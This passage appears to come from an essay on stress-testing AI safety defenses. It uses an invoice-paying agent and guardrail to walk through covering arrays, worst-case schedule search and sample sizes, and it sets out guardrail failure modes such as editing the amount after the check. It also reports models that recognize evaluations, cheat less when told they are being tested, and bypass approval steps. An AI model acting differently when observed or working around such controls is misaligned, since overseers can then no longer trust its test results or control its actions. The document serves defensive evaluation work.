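| 5. Search for the worst schedule an attacker could choose | The hostile network in Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks |
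| 6. Rank assumptions by loss of protection and frequency | Dewar's load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions |
| 7. Publish the operating envelope and monitor its limits | Operational design domains for self-driving vehicles, and Dewar's signposts |

### Stating the guarantee and listing the conditions

A hypothetical agent pays a company's invoices. A guardrail, which is a separate language model, reads each invoice and blocks any payment that would break the company's spending rules.

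In step 1, the developer fills in the blanks in this claim: "Under [conditions], [defense] keeps [harm] below [rate] against [attacker], according to [evidence]." For the guardrail, the claim might read, "If the guardrail replies within 0.5 seconds and the agent waits for the reply, the agent pays fewer than 1% of invoices that break the rules. The attacker can write invoices but cannot change the software. The evidence is 300 test runs." If the developer can't fill in the conditions, the first task is to find them.

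In step 2, the developer compares the test setup with deployment on timing, topology, order of checks, precision, sampling, run length and software defaults.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a partial list of this kind. Before release, another model probes the new one in about 2,100 mostly simulated scenarios. Anthropic names seven blind spots of this audit, including very long runs, groups of agents, languages other than English, and tasks that can't be completed without breaking out of the test environment.

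Safeguards can also differ between test and deployment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company tested that model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated part of the audit, about 720 scenarios, with the production safeguards on, and several scores got slightly worse. When a safeguard intervenes, it can switch the conversation to a less capable model, which behaved worse in other respects.

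The invoice guardrail might have these eight conditions, each with three levels:

| Condition | Nominal level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail's reply time | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| When the agent starts | After the reply | At once | At once, but payments wait |
| If the guardrail times out | Block | Retry once, then block | Allow |
| Guardrail model's precision | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
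| Change to the invoice after the check | None | Wording | Amount |
| Agents in the chain | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Steps in the run | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Randomness in the guardrail's sampling | None | Medium | High |

Ideally the levels come from deployment records, for example a typical value, a rare but real one, and the most extreme one an attacker could cause.

### Varying one condition at a time

Testing every combination of the eight conditions would take 3^8 = 6,561 settings. Varying one condition at a time takes only 17, the nominal setting plus two changes to each condition.

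Because the attacks stay the same, a drop in protection too large to be chance must come from the changed condition. In the example, this step would show that the guardrail fails if the amount changes after the check. Each setting needs many runs with different random seeds, because Qi and colleagues found that the order of training data alone could determine whether a safeguard survived.

If the guardrail works at 8 bits and fails at 4, the developer should also test 5, 6 and 7 to see how suddenly protection falls.

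### Testing pairs of conditions

Some failures need two conditions at once. Suppose the agent takes 1.0 second to decide on a payment and 0.2 seconds to make it, and the software gives up on the guardrail after 3 seconds. Suppose also that lower precision does no harm. These nine settings cover the first four conditions in the table above:

| Setting | Reply time | Agent starts | After a time-out | Precision | Result for a bad invoice |
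|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | After the reply | Block | 16 bits | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.5 s | At once | Retry | 4 bits | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.5 s | At once, payments wait | Allow | 8 bits | Blocked |
| 4 | 1.5 s | After the reply | Retry | 8 bits | Blocked |
| 5 | 1.5 s | At once | Allow | 16 bits | Paid before the reply |
| 6 | 1.5 s | At once, payments wait | Block | 4 bits | Blocked |
| 7 | 5 s | After the reply | Allow | 4 bits | Paid after the time-out |
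| 8 | 5 s | At once | Block | 8 bits | Paid before the reply |
| 9 | 5 s | At once, payments wait | Retry | 16 bits | Blocked |

Varying these four conditions one at a time would also take nine settings, and the guardrail would pass in all of them, because it fails only when a slow reply is combined with either an agent that doesn't wait or software that allows payment after a time-out.

For any two conditions, the nine settings include every combination of their levels. A table with this property is called a pairwise *covering array*. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes covering arrays for software testing.

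Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for 252 combinations in total. A single setting covers 28 of them, so an array needs at least nine settings. But the minimum is 13, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019). In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) used an exhaustive computer search to show that arrays with 12 settings exist for up to seven conditions but not for eight.

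Pairwise testing therefore needs fewer settings than the 17 of step 3, which cover only 140 of the 252 combinations. But step 3 is still worthwhile, for two reasons:

- It shows which condition is to blame. Setting 7 differs from the nominal setting in three ways, so the tester would have to undo the changes one by one to learn that precision played no part.
- It finds levels that break the defense by themselves. In a 13-setting array that uses the levels as evenly as possible, each level appears in four or five settings. If changing the amount always defeats the guardrail, those settings reveal nothing about the other conditions. The developer should fix that problem before testing pairs.

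Swapping the labels of a condition's levels does not affect coverage, so the tester can make one of the 13 settings the nominal one, which step 3 has already tested. The two steps together then need 17 + 12 = 29 settings.

A pairwise array can still miss a failure that needs three conditions. Covering every combination of three takes more settings, but Colbourn and colleagues constructed an array that does this for eight conditions with only 42 settings.

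### Searching for the worst schedule

A *schedule* is the order and timing of events in a run. Attackers can choose a schedule that ordinary tests would rarely produce. Suppose the developer fixes the changing invoice by checking the amount again just before payment, which leaves a gap of 0.05 seconds. If a test changes the amount at a random moment within ten seconds, it hits the gap in only 0.5% of runs. The chance that 300 such runs all miss it is

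0.995^300 = 0.22

or 22%. With a simulated clock, as in TigerBeetle's tests, the tester can instead move the change forward by 0.05 seconds at a time and is certain to hit the gap within 200 runs.

When there are too many schedules to try them all, the search can use a measure of how close each run came to failing. For the guardrail, that could be the time between its reply and the payment. The search keeps the schedules that shorten this margin and modifies them.

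The tester also has to limit what the attacker can do. For example, an attacker might be able to delay a message by up to five seconds and edit their own invoices, but not change the company's clock. Without such limits, the worst schedule the tester finds may be one that no real attacker could arrange.

The worst result in a search is partly due to chance. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 schedules 50 times, and the guardrail's true failure rate is 2% under every schedule. There is an 83% chance that at least one schedule has an observed failure rate of 8% or more. The tester should therefore run the worst schedule again and report only the new results.

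### Ranking the assumptions and publishing the limits

Step 6 needs both the failure rate under a condition and the share of runs in which the condition occurs, as in the model of failure rates at the start. With invented figures, the ranking might look like this:

| Condition | Failure rate | Share of runs | Failures per 10,000 runs | Can an attacker cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail runs at 4 bits | 3% | 40% | 120 | No |
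| Guardrail is slow and the agent starts at once | 90% | 1% | 90 | Yes, with heavy traffic |
| Amount changes after the check | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | Yes, by editing the invoice |

The developer should fix the precision first to guard against accidents, but the changing amount first to guard against attacks, where precision is not on the list. A single combined score would hide this difference, so the suite should report both rankings.

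In step 7, the developer publishes the settings in which the guarantee held and those in which it failed. A claim such as "tested with replies of up to 5 seconds" would mislead users if the guardrail passed only when the agent waited for its reply. The monitor also needs an alarm that goes off before the guardrail's delay reaches the limit. If an agent that starts without waiting can make a payment after 1.2 seconds, an alarm at 0.8 seconds leaves a margin, and the software can block payments until the guardrail speeds up.

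Monitoring also shows whether the frequencies in step 6 were right. A limited, monitored release is a good time to collect these frequencies, but developers of open-weight models usually can't, because they don't see how people run their models.

### How many runs each setting needs

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

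p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean runs support a limit of 10%, and 300 support a limit of 1%. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the cases in the claim. Running the same invoice 300 times would reveal little about other invoices. The rule no longer applies after a failure.

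Here is a budget for the 29 settings and the schedule search. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a 10-step run uses 50,000 input and 5,000 output tokens, it costs

0.05 × $8 + 0.005 × $40 = $0.60

If cost is proportional to the number of steps, a 30-step run costs $1.80 and a 100-step run costs $6. These figures leave out the guardrail's own computation and the testers' time.

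| Part of the test | Settings | Runs per setting | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step settings | 19 | 300 | 5,700 | $3,420 |
| 30-step settings | 5 | 300 | 1,500 | $2,700 |
| 100-step settings | 5 | 300 | 1,500 | $9,000 |
| Schedule search, 10 steps | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | $3,000 |
| New runs of the worst schedule | 1 | 300 | 300 | $180 |
| Total | | | 14,000 | $18,300 |

Testing all 6,561 combinations 300 times each would take almost two million runs and cost about $5.5 million.

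The 1% limit applies to each setting separately. With 29 settings, one or two of the limits could be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the tester would need

ln(29 / 0.05) / 0.01 = 636

clean runs per setting, roughly twice as many. Developers can save money by starting with 30 runs per setting. If a setting has a failure rate of 10% or more, those 30 runs have at least a 95% chance of exposing it.

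### Which of the seven cases the steps would have caught

| Case | Steps most likely to catch it | What the tester would do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocols | 4 and 5 | Combine a malicious machine with late messages, then search for the worst split |
| Detectors of compromised agents | 2 and 3 | Repeat the attacks with task queues |
| Checks before an agent acts | 3 | Change the price while the model is deciding |
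| Constant-time cryptography | None | – |
| Differential privacy | 1 and 2 | Compare the sampling in the proof with the sampling in the code |
| Open-weight models | 3 | Shuffle the training data, or quantize the model to 4 bits |
| Chatbots | 3 | Spread the same warning signs over the conversation |

Consensus needs more than step 3 because neither late messages nor one malicious machine would cause disagreement alone.

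The procedure would probably have missed Hertzbleed. Before 2022, few testers would have listed "the processor's frequency depends on the data" as a condition. Even a tester who tried several processors would have needed the right malformed messages. Finding those messages took research into SIKE's mathematics, which a list of settings can't replace.

Steps 6 and 7 might have helped at Dhahran, although they do not find new assumptions. They would have required the Army to estimate how often batteries ran for long periods and to give crews a limit in hours.

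This table makes the procedure look better than it is, because a condition is easy to list once it has caused a failure.

### Objections to the procedure

Cost is a serious objection for some defenses. Five of the 29 settings account for about half of the $18,300, only because their runs are longer. A developer testing agents that work for weeks could not afford 300 runs per setting and would have to publish a weaker limit, such as 10% after 30 runs, or no limit for runs of that length.

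A larger problem is that nobody can test a condition that is missing from the list. Two teams can estimate how much is missing by working separately, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one team lists 20 conditions, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The teams have found 23 between them, so the method estimates that about two are missing. The real number is probably higher, because the method assumes that each condition is equally easy to find, and Hertzbleed would have been hard for both teams to find.

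Critics could also say that good defenses will fail the suite because of conditions that never occur in practice, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argued about federated learning. Step 6 addresses this if the developer has realistic figures for how often each condition occurs.

Developers might also tune a defense to the suite. A guardrail that passes at 1.5 and 5 seconds could still fail at 3. Independent evaluators can keep some levels and attacks secret and generate a new covering array for each release. An array uses only 13 of the 6,561 combinations, so a new one would mostly contain settings the developer has never seen. But users can't check an operating envelope while its tests are secret, so evaluators could publish the old settings once they have replaced them.

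### When a model recognizes the test

The suite also depends on a hidden assumption, that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. A model's ability to tell the two apart is called *evaluation awareness*.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model records of both and asked which was which. In random pairings of a test with a real conversation, the models judged the test more likely to be a test between 76% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not match any company's traffic. Models may also notice tests less often when nobody asks.

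Models sometimes raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognized all three scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

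A model can also recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many fictional months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, and nothing in the text mentioned grading, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise. The same problem could affect a test of long chatbot conversations.

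For several recent models, Anthropic has counted the audit transcripts in which such internal signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the figures:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

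As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about how far awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect in one environment built to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, older models are a poor guide to how newer ones respond to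 tests.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 internally treated a situation as a fake scenario testing whether it would refuse, but complied anyway.

The worst case for the suite is a model that never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model completes 300 runs without misbehavior but recognizes 43% of them as tests. Only the other 171 runs are evidence about deployment, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the misbehavior rate of 3/171, or 1.8%, instead of 1%. Even that limit could be too low, because the scenarios the model fails to recognize may also be the ones least likely to make it misbehave.

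Testers can measure part of the effect by treating awareness as a ninth condition. Its three levels could be prompts that describe the run as a test, describe it as real use, or do neither. This adds two settings to step 3 and none to step 4, because the minimum that Kokkala and colleagues list for nine conditions is also 13. A model may not believe the prompt, but testers with access to its activations can try to change its belief directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it acted as it did with real users.

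Another partial remedy is to build tests from real usage. OpenAI researchers have taken real conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. But the earlier replies still come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style affected whether a conversation looked like a test even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Anthropic starts some audits from real internal sessions, but only sparingly, partly because one model's transcript is unnatural for the next model.

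Monitoring in step 7 checks the test results without depending on fooling the model. If a failure is much more common in use than predicted from the tests, either the conditions or the model's behavior must have differed between testing and use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around approval steps in the audit, and monitoring of internal use caught it bypassing similar controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses examined. We can't tell from these results whether the rates agree, because the audit deliberately sets up tempting situations and uses a scale of 1 to 10.
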